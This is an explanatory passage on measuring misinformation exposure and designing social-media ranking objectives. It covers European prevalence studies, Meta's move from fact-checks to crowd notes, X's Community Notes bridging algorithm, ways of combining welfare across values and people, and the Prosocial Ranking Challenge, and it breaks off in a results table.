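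Website ratings also can't identify misinformation in a video that doesn't link to a website. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) describes a YouTube video in which "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated character, claims that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views and no label identifying her as AI-generated. In the same study, AI-generated posts made up 24% of the misinformation found on TikTok and 19% of that found on YouTube.

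Fact-checks apply to particular claims, but a platform can extend them to matching copies of the same content. In 2023, Meta put warnings based on its fact-checking partners' articles on more than 9.2 million pieces of Facebook content in Australia alone, according to Queensland University of Technology. But fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post, so Budak and colleagues warn that counting fact-checked claims can understate exposure to misinformation.

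Crowd notes depend on agreement among contributors with different views, whereas professional fact-checkers try to establish the truth from evidence (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, 2025). A post without a note may be accurate, or contributors may not have agreed on one. On X, only about 11.5% of proposed notes are published (*The Synthetic Media Shift*, 2026).

Experts who judge posts individually still need a definition of misinformation. Science Feedback's fact-checkers label a post as misinformation if it states or "clearly implies" a false or misleading claim that may cause public harm. They label a post "borderline" if it feeds a misleading narrative without necessarily containing a falsehood. The vaccination story could get either label, depending on how clearly the fact-checker thinks the headline implies a cause. The choice of label changes the count in the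 example from 7 to 67.

### Views, totals and averages

Outside researchers often can't see how many people viewed a post, so they count public reactions instead. This exaggerates exposure if people share false stories more readily than they read them. Budak and colleagues cite an American study in which fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links publicly shared on Facebook at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

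Science Feedback's "misinformation premium" also uses reactions. On X, accounts that repeatedly post false or misleading information get about ten times as many reactions per post per follower as credible accounts. But credible accounts have more followers, and if the share of followers who react tends to fall as an account grows, part of the premium comes from this difference in audience size.

When measuring exposure to misinformation, the total it is compared with matters as much as the count. Before the 2016 US election, Russian trolls' posts on Facebook reached as many as 126 million Americans, yet Facebook estimated that those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in its feed. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around that election, whereas fake news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media diet in a study that included television. Someone studying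 what shapes public opinion has good reason to include television, but a company trying to improve its feed does not, because it can change only the feed.

An average can also hide how unevenly misinformation is spread across users. In one study that Budak and colleagues cite, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Suppose that 100 people have 1,000 views each, and that 1% of all 100,000 views are of such links. With the same concentration, one person would have 800 of those 1,000 views, making up 80% of her feed, and the other 99 people would average about two each.

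A fixed ranking penalty may do little for that heavy reader. Suppose a platform subtracts 0.1 from the score of every post that links to a low-rated site. For someone who rarely clicks on such posts, the score might fall from 0.15 to 0.05, and the post would rank too low to be seen. For the heavy reader, it might fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and the post would stay near the top. Budak and colleagues argue that platforms should be accountable for exposure among the heaviest readers, where they think real-world harm is most likely. A company could add a second measure, such as the number of users for whom misinformation exceeds a tenth of views. But heavy readers have often sought this material out, so reducing it means overriding their choices, which raises difficulties for a definition of welfare.

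### Prevalence in Europe

Science Feedback leads a project that measures prevalence, the share of misinformation in what people see, on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its first report, *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), covers posts from spring 2025, and the second covers posts from October 2025. Both use indicators drawn up for the European Union's disinformation code.

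The researchers searched for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. After a language model had removed irrelevant posts, they drew 500 posts per platform and country, giving a post with 1 million views 100 times the chance of one with 10,000. Fact-checkers then labelled the posts. The project defines prevalence as:

misinformation ÷ (misinformation + credible + unverifiable)

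"Unverifiable" mostly means opinion. If the vaccination story in the invented feed is borderline and everything else is credible or opinion, prevalence is 7 ÷ (7 + 133), or 5.0%, because the story is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. A second measure, "problematic content", adds borderline and abusive posts to both, which gives 67 ÷ 200, or 33.5%.

| Platform, October 2025 | Misinformation | Problematic content |
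|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 4.1% |

X has a slightly lower estimate than YouTube on the first measure but a clearly higher one on the second, so even the order of the platforms depends on the measure.

The European figures come only from posts that the project found by searching for risky subjects, so they don't show that a quarter of TikTok is misinformation. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "Zelensky", and the other half were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The fact-checkers dropped keywords from the second half if the first 20 results included no viral misinformation. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) shows that TikTok's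 figure in the first wave falls from 20.1% to 11.2% if the total includes every post the fact-checkers labelled. The European figures don't contradict the much lower percentages from Budak and colleagues, which mostly refer to people's whole news or media diets.

The choice of keywords is also the largest source of uncertainty that Amarasinghe and colleagues found. Sampling error alone gave TikTok's 20.1% a range of 17.9% to 22.6%. When they also allowed for different keywords and labelling mistakes, the range widened to 14.8%–26.9%, which includes the 25.0% from the second wave. The reported rise on TikTok may be real, especially if the keywords caused similar errors in both waves, but it is less certain than the second report suggests. TikTok and YouTube, the two platforms with notable rises, had also given the project direct access to data for the second wave.

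Labelling was a smaller problem. Two fact-checkers agreed on 85% of posts, and many of their disagreements were over whether a post was credible or unverifiable. Those disagreements don't affect prevalence, because both labels count only toward the total.

Platforms could avoid the keyword problem by supplying random samples, but only LinkedIn did. The highlights of Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) give prevalence figures for violence and nudity but not for misinformation. Such figures also depend on the reviewers who label the content. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found problems with completeness and consistency in the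 official transparency data of all eight platforms they examined.

### True stories with larger effects

Low exposure would be reassuring if every view did equally little harm. Researchers disagree about how much harm misinformation does, and Scientific American describes a commentary in *Nature* that calls it a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand addressed part of this dispute in a 2024 paper in *Science* on Facebook and COVID-19 vaccines. They defined the impact of a piece of content by combining two quantities:

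impact = exposure × persuasive effect per view

Falsehoods flagged by fact-checkers were more persuasive per view than unflagged misleading stories, but far fewer people saw them, according to MIT Sloan (2024). CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that more than 50 million Facebook users saw a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The story had over six times as many views as all flagged content combined. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that, overall, unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation.

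The same calculation works for the invented feed. Suppose the four views of checked claims also concern vaccines, and each lowers a reader's willingness to be vaccinated by 3 points on some scale, while each view of the newspaper story lowers it by 1. The false claims then have a total impact of 12 points and the story 60. To match the story's total, the false claims would have to be 15 times as persuasive per view as the story. A ranker that minimised exposure to checked claims would therefore leave most of the total effect in place.

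This is a strong argument against treating a low count of false posts as success, but using impact as the ranking objective raises other problems. According to VaccineNation, the best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. An accurate warning about a side effect would also imply this, so a ranker that minimised impact would hide it. There were good medical grounds for treating lower willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine as a harm, but a platform that demoted true stories about immigration or taxes because they changed people's minds would be taking a side.

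The evidence also concerns people's intentions to get vaccinated. In an exploratory analysis, Allen and colleagues estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content, but any such estimate depends on how often people who intend to get vaccinated do so.

### Meta replaces fact-checks with notes

Under Meta's fact-checking programme, Facebook reduced the distribution of posts that partner organisations rated "False", "Altered" or "Partly False", according to *Community Notes* (2025). In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and introduce crowd notes, which it said would not reduce a post's distribution. The change therefore removed a ranking penalty as well as a source of labels.

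There is reasonable evidence that Facebook's old fact-checking programme worked. In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues studied the French news agency AFP, one of Facebook's partners, for 18 months. One of the researchers worked there as a fact-checker and recorded 944 hoax stories. They compared stories that AFP checked with similar ones that it left aside, and found that fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, part of the reduction may have come from users' own behaviour instead of Facebook's penalty. AFP also didn't choose which stories to check at random. It left some aside because it lacked time or conclusive evidence, and those might have spread differently anyway.

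The evidence on notes is mixed. *The Synthetic Media Shift* cites an early study that found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced notes for everyone, probably because the notes came too late. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), however, cites work that found notes do reduce the spread of misleading posts. These findings are compatible. If a post gets 80% of its views before a note appears, and the note halves the rest, total exposure falls by only 10%.

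In September 2026, Meta said that notes were appearing on twice as many American posts a day as fact-checks had. Indicator found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Both companies' contributors may be correcting other posts, but Meta's figure doesn't show how many views the posts with notes had or how harmful they were.

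Public evidence doesn't yet show whether replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes has led Americans to see more misinformation on Meta's services. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says that Meta supplied some figures confidentially and that the board did not evaluate how well notes work in the United States. The board still had serious doubts about relying on notes, because few appear and many are late. The European prevalence studies can't settle the question, because Meta has kept its fact-checking partners outside the United States. That may change, as the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that Meta is testing notes in 16 countries and hopes they will end the need for the fact-checking programme there.

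### Re-ranking by credibility

A feed can also use a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, define a post's credibility, c, as the probability that a random human rater would judge it not to be misinformation. Their method takes the platform's order as given and looks for a new one that minimises:

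α × (total places moved) − Σ qₚcₚ

Here cₚ is the credibility of the post in place p, and qₚ is the chance that the user gets that far, modelled as λᵖ. With λ = 0.8, the chance is 0.8 for the first post, 0.64 for the second and so on. The weight α sets the penalty for moving a post by one place.

Suppose the first post has a credibility of 0.2 and the second 0.9. Swapping them raises the sum by (0.8 − 0.64) × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.112. Each post moves one place, so the swap is worthwhile if α is below 0.056. If the same two posts were in places 10 and 11, the gain would be 0.015 and α would have to be below about 0.0075. The method therefore mainly reorders the top of the feed. It doesn't need access to the platform's scores, so a browser extension could run it.

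To estimate a post's credibility, Bayiz and colleagues combine crowd notes, users' ratings of those notes and a verdict from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. If the model finds no misinformation, its verdict counts as much as ten ratings. Suppose the model finds no misinformation in a false post, but one note calls the post misleading. If 30 people rate the note helpful and 10 rate it unhelpful, the unhelpful ratings and the model's verdict count toward the post's credibility, which is (10 + 10) ÷ 50, or 0.4. If only two people have rated the note, both as helpful, credibility is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. The model's mistakes therefore affect credibility most for new posts, before many people have rated the notes.

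The calculation also counts an "unhelpful" rating as a vote that the post is accurate, although the rater might just think the note is badly written. Because it adds up ratings, it drops X's requirement that people who usually disagree both find the note helpful.

On claims that PolitiFact had checked, the best version of the model reached an F1 of 79%. PolitiFact uses six grades of truth, so the researchers had to choose which grades to count as misinformation. The lowest three grades cover 600 of the 1,165 claims, and the lowest four cover 800. All the models they tested matched PolitiFact best when the lowest four counted as misinformation, although other researchers usually count only the lowest three.

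Bayiz and colleagues tested the re-ranking on simulated feeds of posts from X's notes data, initially ordered by likes. For a user who sees about five posts, the trade-off between likes and credibility was within 4% of the best possible. That shows the method works well without the platform's scores. The researchers did not show the new order to any users, so the test can't show whether people would accept it or believe fewer falsehoods.

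### The charge of political bias

When Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme, he said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Indicator notes that he gave no evidence. The programme's fact-checkers had to follow a code that requires nonpartisanship, though that doesn't prove they complied.

Counting the labels on each side can't show whether fact-checkers are even-handed. Suppose that two groups, each supporting a different party, write 1,000 posts each, and fact-checkers label 10 false posts from the first group and 30 from the second. If the groups wrote 20 and 60 false posts, the fact-checkers caught half of each group's and were even-handed. If both groups wrote 40, the fact-checkers caught a quarter of the first group's and three quarters of the second's.

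Some evidence supports the first explanation. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of visits to untrustworthy websites during the 2016 campaign, according to Budak and colleagues. An accurate penalty on those sites would therefore affect conservatives more. But the finding depends on a list of untrustworthy sites, so someone who thinks the list is biased has no reason to accept the finding.

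Other evidence suggests that fact-checkers' choice of what to check matters. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) cites a study that found American fact-checkers were uneven in which false statements about politicians they checked. Uneven selection would be a fair criticism of an exposure measure even if every verdict were correct, though it could also reflect which false statements are most prominent.

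A better test would have raters from both parties judge a random sample of posts, then compare how many of each side's false posts fact-checkers had caught. Searching by keyword could reintroduce the bias, because a list with too few phrases from the left would miss false posts from that side. Two of Science Feedback's examples of terms typical of misinformation, "climate scam" and "remigration", are used mostly on the right.

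Crowd notes address this criticism differently, by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. As a result, a false claim may get no note if one side firmly believes it. A platform that used notes as its only label for misinformation could then record the least misinformation on the subjects where its users disagree most about the facts.

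## Combining scores across values and across people

A platform that scores posts for engagement, civility and accuracy still has to rank them in a single order. The rule it uses to combine the scores determines how much of one value it gives up for another. The platform also needs a rule for combining scores across people, because a post that pleases one group may upset another.

### Weights, floors and the frontier

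Suppose a platform scores three posts from 0 to 1 for engagement and civility, multiplies each civility score by a weight, and adds the result to the post's engagement score.

| Post | Engagement | Civility | Score, civility weight 0.5 | Score, civility weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rant | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Debate | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| Explainer | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.25 |

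The rant ranks first when the weight is below 0.6, the debate when it is between 0.6 and 1.5, and the explainer when it is above 1.5. The platform could instead drop every post below a minimum civility score and rank the rest by engagement. A minimum of 0.75 leaves only the explainer.

A weighted sum trades civility for engagement at a fixed rate, just as X's formula trades likes for replies. With a floor, engagement cannot make up for falling short, and civility above the floor adds nothing to the score. The debate misses the floor by 0.05, which could easily be a classifier's mistake, and disappears from the feed. In the weighted sum, the same mistake would change its score by 0.05 at most. Floors therefore make more sense for things that should be excluded however popular they are, such as threats, and for scores that are accurate near the cut-off. Similarly, Stray and colleagues argue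 that a system may need to encode rights that other people's preferences cannot override.

Multiplying the two scores is a compromise. The debate ranks first with 0.42, followed by the explainer with 0.36 and the rant with 0.18. A post with no civility scores zero, however engaging it is.

Some posts can be ranked without deciding how much civility is worth relative to engagement. A post with engagement 0.5 and civility 0.6 is worse than the debate on both counts, so any sensible rule ranks it lower. The posts that no other post beats in this way form the Pareto frontier. The rant, the debate and the explainer are all on it, so a feed full of rants could still be called "Pareto efficient".

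Weighted sums can also miss part of the frontier. Suppose a sarcastic reply scores 0.7 on engagement and 0.4 on civility. No other post beats it on both scores, yet no weight on civility puts it first, because the rant beats it at weights below 1 and the debate beats it at weights above a third. A civility floor of 0.3 would put it first. The weighted sum never ranks it first because a feed of 60% rants and 40% debates has the same average civility, 0.4, and a higher average engagement, 0.78. That is a good reason to prefer the mixture if polite posts make up for rants elsewhere in the feed, but not if each rant does harm that polite posts can't offset.

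A floor on the average civility of a whole feed is in effect a weight on civility. If the feed has only rants and debates and its average civility must be at least 0.45, the most engaging mixture is half of each. Raising the floor by 0.1 then lowers engagement by 0.06, which is the same trade-off as in a weighted sum that adds 0.6 times civility to engagement.

Software can search for the weights that do best on a company's measures, but the designer first has to decide what counts as best. For example, Stray and colleagues ask whether a product is better if people view more items but spend less time on it and report less satisfaction.

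### Adding up people

Suppose a service has 800 users in one group and 200 in another. A joke at the smaller group's expense pleases 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one. A storm warning pleases 60% of each group.

| Rule | Joke | Storm warning |
|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 740 people | 600 people |
| Average of the two groups' rates | 50% | 60% |
| Rate in the least satisfied group | 10% | 60% |

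Economists call this kind of rule a social welfare function. It combines how well off each person is into one number for the whole group. With these approval rates, the joke has the higher total approval whenever the larger group makes up more than 62.5% of users.

All three rules count everyone's approval equally. 180 people in the smaller group didn't like the joke, and some of them may have been hurt. If each of the 180 lost 0.8 times as much as a person who liked it gained, the joke's total would fall to 596, just below the storm warning's (assuming the warning upset nobody). That 0.8 can't be measured, because people's feelings have no common unit. A company can rescale everybody's ratings to run from 0 to 1, but this assumes that the best post of the day is worth the same to each person. If the company averages over views instead of users, someone who sees 500 posts a day counts fifty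 times as much as someone who sees ten.

A personalised feed avoids some of these conflicts by showing the joke only to people who will probably enjoy it. That doesn't work for things that are the same for every user, such as the weights in the value model or a correction shown under a post. It also doesn't help people who are affected by posts they never see.

The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of rule, so a company's promise to protect its least satisfied group means little unless it also says how it draws the groups. Suppose the company divides the same 1,000 users by age instead, and each half contains 400 people from the larger group and 100 from the smaller. The joke now pleases 74% of both halves and beats the storm warning under all three rules.

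### Bridging in Community Notes

Bridging rewards content that gets approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is the algorithm that scores Community Notes, the crowdsourced notes on X. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the system under its earlier name. The algorithm infers who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone, so nobody has to sort the raters into groups.

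A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model predicts each rating as:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

μ is the general mean, which reflects how readily raters approve of notes overall. The rater term, iᵤ, is higher for lenient raters, and the note term, iₙ, is higher for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, fₙ, and is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. Publication depends only on the note term, which must reach 0.40.

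Suppose 1,000 raters judge two notes exactly as the users judged the joke and the storm warning. Put the larger group's viewpoint at +1 and the smaller group's at −1, and let μ + iᵤ be 0.3 for everyone. For the divisive note, the average ratings give two equations:

0.9 = 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ

0.1 = 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ

The solution is iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.4, so the model attributes much of the note's popularity to its viewpoint. For the other note, both averages are 0.6, which gives iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0. This second note scores higher although 140 fewer people like it, and the sizes of the groups do not affect the scores.

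Neither note would appear, because in this example a note needs an average approval of 70% across the two sides. It doesn't need 70% from each. If one side approved unanimously and 45% of the other side agreed, the note term would be 0.425 and the note would pass. Bridging is therefore more forgiving here than a rule that looks only at the least satisfied group. (X also holds back notes whose own viewpoint is 0.5 or more from the centre in either direction.)

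Unlike the example, the real model penalises large values when it fits the ratings. In the 2022 version, the penalty on the note term was five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints, so the model explained ratings by viewpoint where it could. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the current penalty works like adding nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note, so a note whose term would eventually settle at 0.5 needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Of some 530,000 notes that had passed every other test in the core model, a third lacked only more ratings of the same quality. The penalty keeps out weak notes that happen to get good ratings early, but it also delays good notes. Wojcik and colleagues chose it because they were more worried about showing poor notes than about missing good ones.

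They compared bridging with the system's earlier rule, under which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". In a survey in December 2021, Twitter users who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than users who saw no note. For notes chosen by the earlier rule, the figure was 22%. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points. The team had used this survey to choose its algorithm, so the 41% probably overstates the effect of bridging. In a new survey in April 2022, the figure was 26%. In a live test, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts, but that test compared notes with no notes, so it doesn't show which rule chooses better notes.

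### When the two sides don't agree

Wojcik and colleagues warned that a rule based on agreement might fail on contentious subjects and, in an extreme case, work well only on trivial ones. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found a similar pattern in four elections.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published, same period |
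|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation were published. Election notes may also be worse on average, since people write some of them to make political opponents look bad, so the gap alone doesn't show that X withheld accurate corrections.

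In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. He had gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival, but an automated news feed had updated the other candidates' totals a minute before his. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) counts 60 notes on 29 such posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but X showed none of the 60. The notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed. This is a single case that drew attention because the system failed, but it shows that one side's refusal to endorse a note can block a correction that anyone could check in the county's records.

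The model also accounts for only one kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings, using two dimensions to describe each rater's viewpoint instead of one. The first matched the left-right divide, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Adding the second dimension reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3%. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

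Using both viewpoints wouldn't by itself get these notes shown. Their note terms are low in either version of the model, and some of the notes may simply be less helpful. X would also have to decide whether to require agreement on both viewpoints, which would be stricter than the present rule, or on either one, which would be looser. It would still face the problem of choosing groups, even though the software draws the lines between them.

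The raters aren't a cross-section of users either. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority casts a disproportionate share of the ratings and is considerably more polarised than other contributors. In the 2022 version, raters had to match the eventual verdict on at least 66% of the ratings used to check agreement. Together with a check on people who wrote notes, this requirement removed about half of all raters. The agreement requirement screens out careless people, but it can also screen out people with unusual views who are right. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that rewarding agreement pushes minority raters towards the majority.

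*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests the Community Notes algorithm in simulations. The algorithm withheld 1.3% of helpful notes when every rater judged every note, but more than 40% in every condition tested when ratings were as sparse as they are on X. The results were much worse when a small share of raters deliberately marked down good notes. The researchers decided which simulated notes were helpful, so they could count mistakes that nobody can count on X, but the exact rates depend on their assumptions about raters.

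Ranking a whole feed by bridging also leaves little room for content that matters to only one group. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining bridging with "balancing", which gives every relevant community a fair share of attention. The pairing comes from a 1947 American commission on press freedom, which wanted news to consist of what a diverse society could agree on and divisive opinion to be represented with balance. Balancing requires a definition of "fair". In the example with 1,000 users, the smaller group's fair share could be 20%, based on its size, or 50%, because it is one of two communities.

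### The worst-affected users

As with misinformation, an average can hide a few people with very high exposure. Suppose 100 people use a service that sometimes shows videos promoting dangerous diets. Under one ranking, 95 people see one such video a week and the other five see 41 each. Under another, everyone sees four. The average is three videos a week under the first ranking and four under the second, so a ranker that minimises the average would use the first, despite the much higher exposure of five people.

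One alternative is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance that averages over only the worst cases. With the worst 5% as the cut-off, the first ranking has a CVaR of 41 and the second a CVaR of 4. A designer can use it as a kind of floor:

maximise average positive feedback, subject to CVaR of exposure ≤ a chosen limit

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a recommender of this type from a 2020 workshop paper by Singh and colleagues. The recommender maximises users' positive feedback while limiting their cumulative exposure to health risks.

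Protecting the worst cases usually lowers average performance. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), an ad recommendation system constrained in this way earned fewer clicks on average but did better in its worst cases.

Two beliefs could lead someone to prefer the second ranking. One is that harm grows faster than exposure, so that the forty-first diet video does more damage than the first. If harm grew with the square of exposure, the first ranking would cause an average of 85 units of harm per person and the second 16, so an ordinary average of harm would favor the second. Researchers could test this belief. The other belief, which no experiment can test, is that people who are worse off deserve extra weight even if each video does the same harm.

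CVaR also doesn't depend on who is in the worst 5%. If a new ranking spared the five heavy viewers and flooded five other people instead, the average and the CVaR would both stay the same. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm to an individual by comparison with what would have happened to that person otherwise. By that standard, the new ranking harms five people. Nobody can observe the same person under both rankings, so the company would have to estimate which people are harmed.

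### Creators who may leave

A ranking can also affect readers by driving creators away, as in the earlier example with two producers. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six users and three creators, where each creator needs two viewers per round to stay. A user gets more value from a creator whose work is closer to her interests. The table sets a small quantity in the example to 0.1.

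| User | Best match, first round | Best match, later rounds | Matching that keeps all creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1, 2 and 4 | 2.0 each | 2.0 each | 2.0 each |
| User 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| User 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| User 6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

If the system always gives each user her best match, the third creator gets only user 6 and leaves. User 6 then has nothing she likes. The better plan sends user 5 to the third creator and user 3 to the second, who would otherwise have one viewer too few. Users 3 and 5 each lose 0.2 per round so that user 6 can keep 2.0.

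Most people would probably accept that trade, but the same objective can lead to a harsher one. In a second example, the larger of two creators needs ten viewers and has nine. Moving one more user to that creator lowers that user's welfare by 0.8 and prevents a loss of 0.1 for each of the other nine. Total welfare rises by 0.1, so a system that maximises the total makes the move, while one that minimises the largest loss to any one user does not.

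This objective does not include creators' own welfare. Creators matter only because users would miss them, so a creator whom nobody would miss can lose her income without changing the total. Including creators' welfare makes conflict harder to avoid. Stray and colleagues point out that creators necessarily compete for the same attention, whereas improving one user's feed need not make another's worse.

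### Four parties and the people outside

Lee and Sundaram (2026), in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, give creators, readers, the platform and society a formula each.

| Party | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Creators | Sum of the value they place on having each post seen |
| Readers | Sum of their interest in each post seen, minus the cost of the attention it takes |
| Platform | Number of posts seen |
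| Society | Sum of the quality scores of the posts seen |

In one model, reading a post takes more attention the further down the feed it is. The post in place R takes ((R − 1)/(D − 1))², where D sets how far a reader can reasonably scroll. The reader's welfare is the total interest of the posts read minus the attention they take. Suppose D is 5 and every post has an interest of 0.5. A reader who judges the attention correctly stops after three posts, with a welfare of 1.19. A reader who perceives only half of it reads five and ends up with 0.63. This misjudgement raises the platform's welfare, which here equals the number of posts read, from 3 to 5.

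Lee and Sundaram propose having creators bid for places in their followers' feeds and taxing those who post low-quality material. In simulations on a real network, their auctions produced 36.3% more welfare for creators than the other feeds they tested. The platform sets the tax by choosing explicitly how much to value readers relative to creators.

The formula for society can give many bad posts a higher total than a few good ones, because quality scores run from 0 to 1 and no post can lower the total. Ten misleading posts with a quality of 0.3 add up to 3.0, while three excellent ones at 0.9 add up to only 2.7. An average would fix that example, but it would ignore how many people saw the posts. If scores could be negative, bad posts would lower the total, but someone would have to decide what level of quality counts as zero.

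The model also represents society only as a property of posts, and it counts the welfare of users but not of people without accounts. Suppose a false rumour about a shopkeeper gives 10,000 readers 0.01 units of amusement each and reduces her welfare by 50 units through lost trade and sleep. Even if the platform counted her loss, the readers' total gain of 100 units would outweigh it in a plain sum. A limit on how much the feed may harm any one person could rule the rumour out. But if she has never used the service, the platform can record the readers' clicks but has no data on her loss.

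## What happened when such objectives were tested in live feeds

A rule for combining scores may look sensible and still not help the people who read the feed, so researchers have to test it by changing real feeds and measuring something other than the score the ranker optimizes. The broadest public test so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to submit ranking algorithms, ran three winning entries alongside two rankers they chose themselves, and compared all five with the platforms' ordinary feeds. The experiment ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the US election campaign, with 9,386 participants.

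Each participant installed a browser extension. When someone opened one of the three sites, the extension sent the first posts in the feed, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which returned an altered feed half a second later. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so the delay could not explain any difference between the groups.

### Five definitions of a better feed

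| Ranker | What counts as better | Change to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | A high average of six scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity | Reorders posts and comments |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same average, minus nine scores for bad qualities | Reorders posts and comments |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Posts that go against what people expect of Democrats or Republicans | Replaces the most political 20% of posts |
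| Diverse Approval | Political posts that both sides would probably value | Replaces political posts, and adds more if they make up under 15% |
| Add News | Recent posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings | Adds news, up to 15% of the feed |

The second ranker gives the bad qualities the same total weight as the good ones. Fearmongering and stereotyping each lower a post's score by up to 1/6 of a point, a threat by up to 1/8 and moral outrage by up to 1/18. Moral outrage has a small weight because the researchers averaged it with scapegoating and alienation, which had closely related scores, and counted the three as one quality. Fearmongering by itself can therefore lower a post's score more than a threat by itself, though a real threat would probably score for toxicity as well. The researchers also dropped a classifier for nuance after finding that it mostly detected long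 comments.

Challenging Stereotypes used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find surprising posts. The model's instructions gave examples such as Texas producing more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval used a smaller model to rate each post from 1 to 5 as an average Democrat and an average Republican would, and kept the lower rating. This applies the rule that counts only the least satisfied group, but with a model's guesses instead of people's ratings. The team did not systematically check those guesses. Add News classified posts by their publisher's political leaning, not their own content. It drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, then picked those closest to what each person's feed already contained.

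None of these scores measures how a reader feels, so the researchers measured that separately, with surveys.

### Less polarization, worse experience

The main measure of polarization combined how much more warmly people felt towards members of their own party than towards members of the other, and how much more comfortable they were having friends in their own party. The measure of experience used people's reports of whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

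| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
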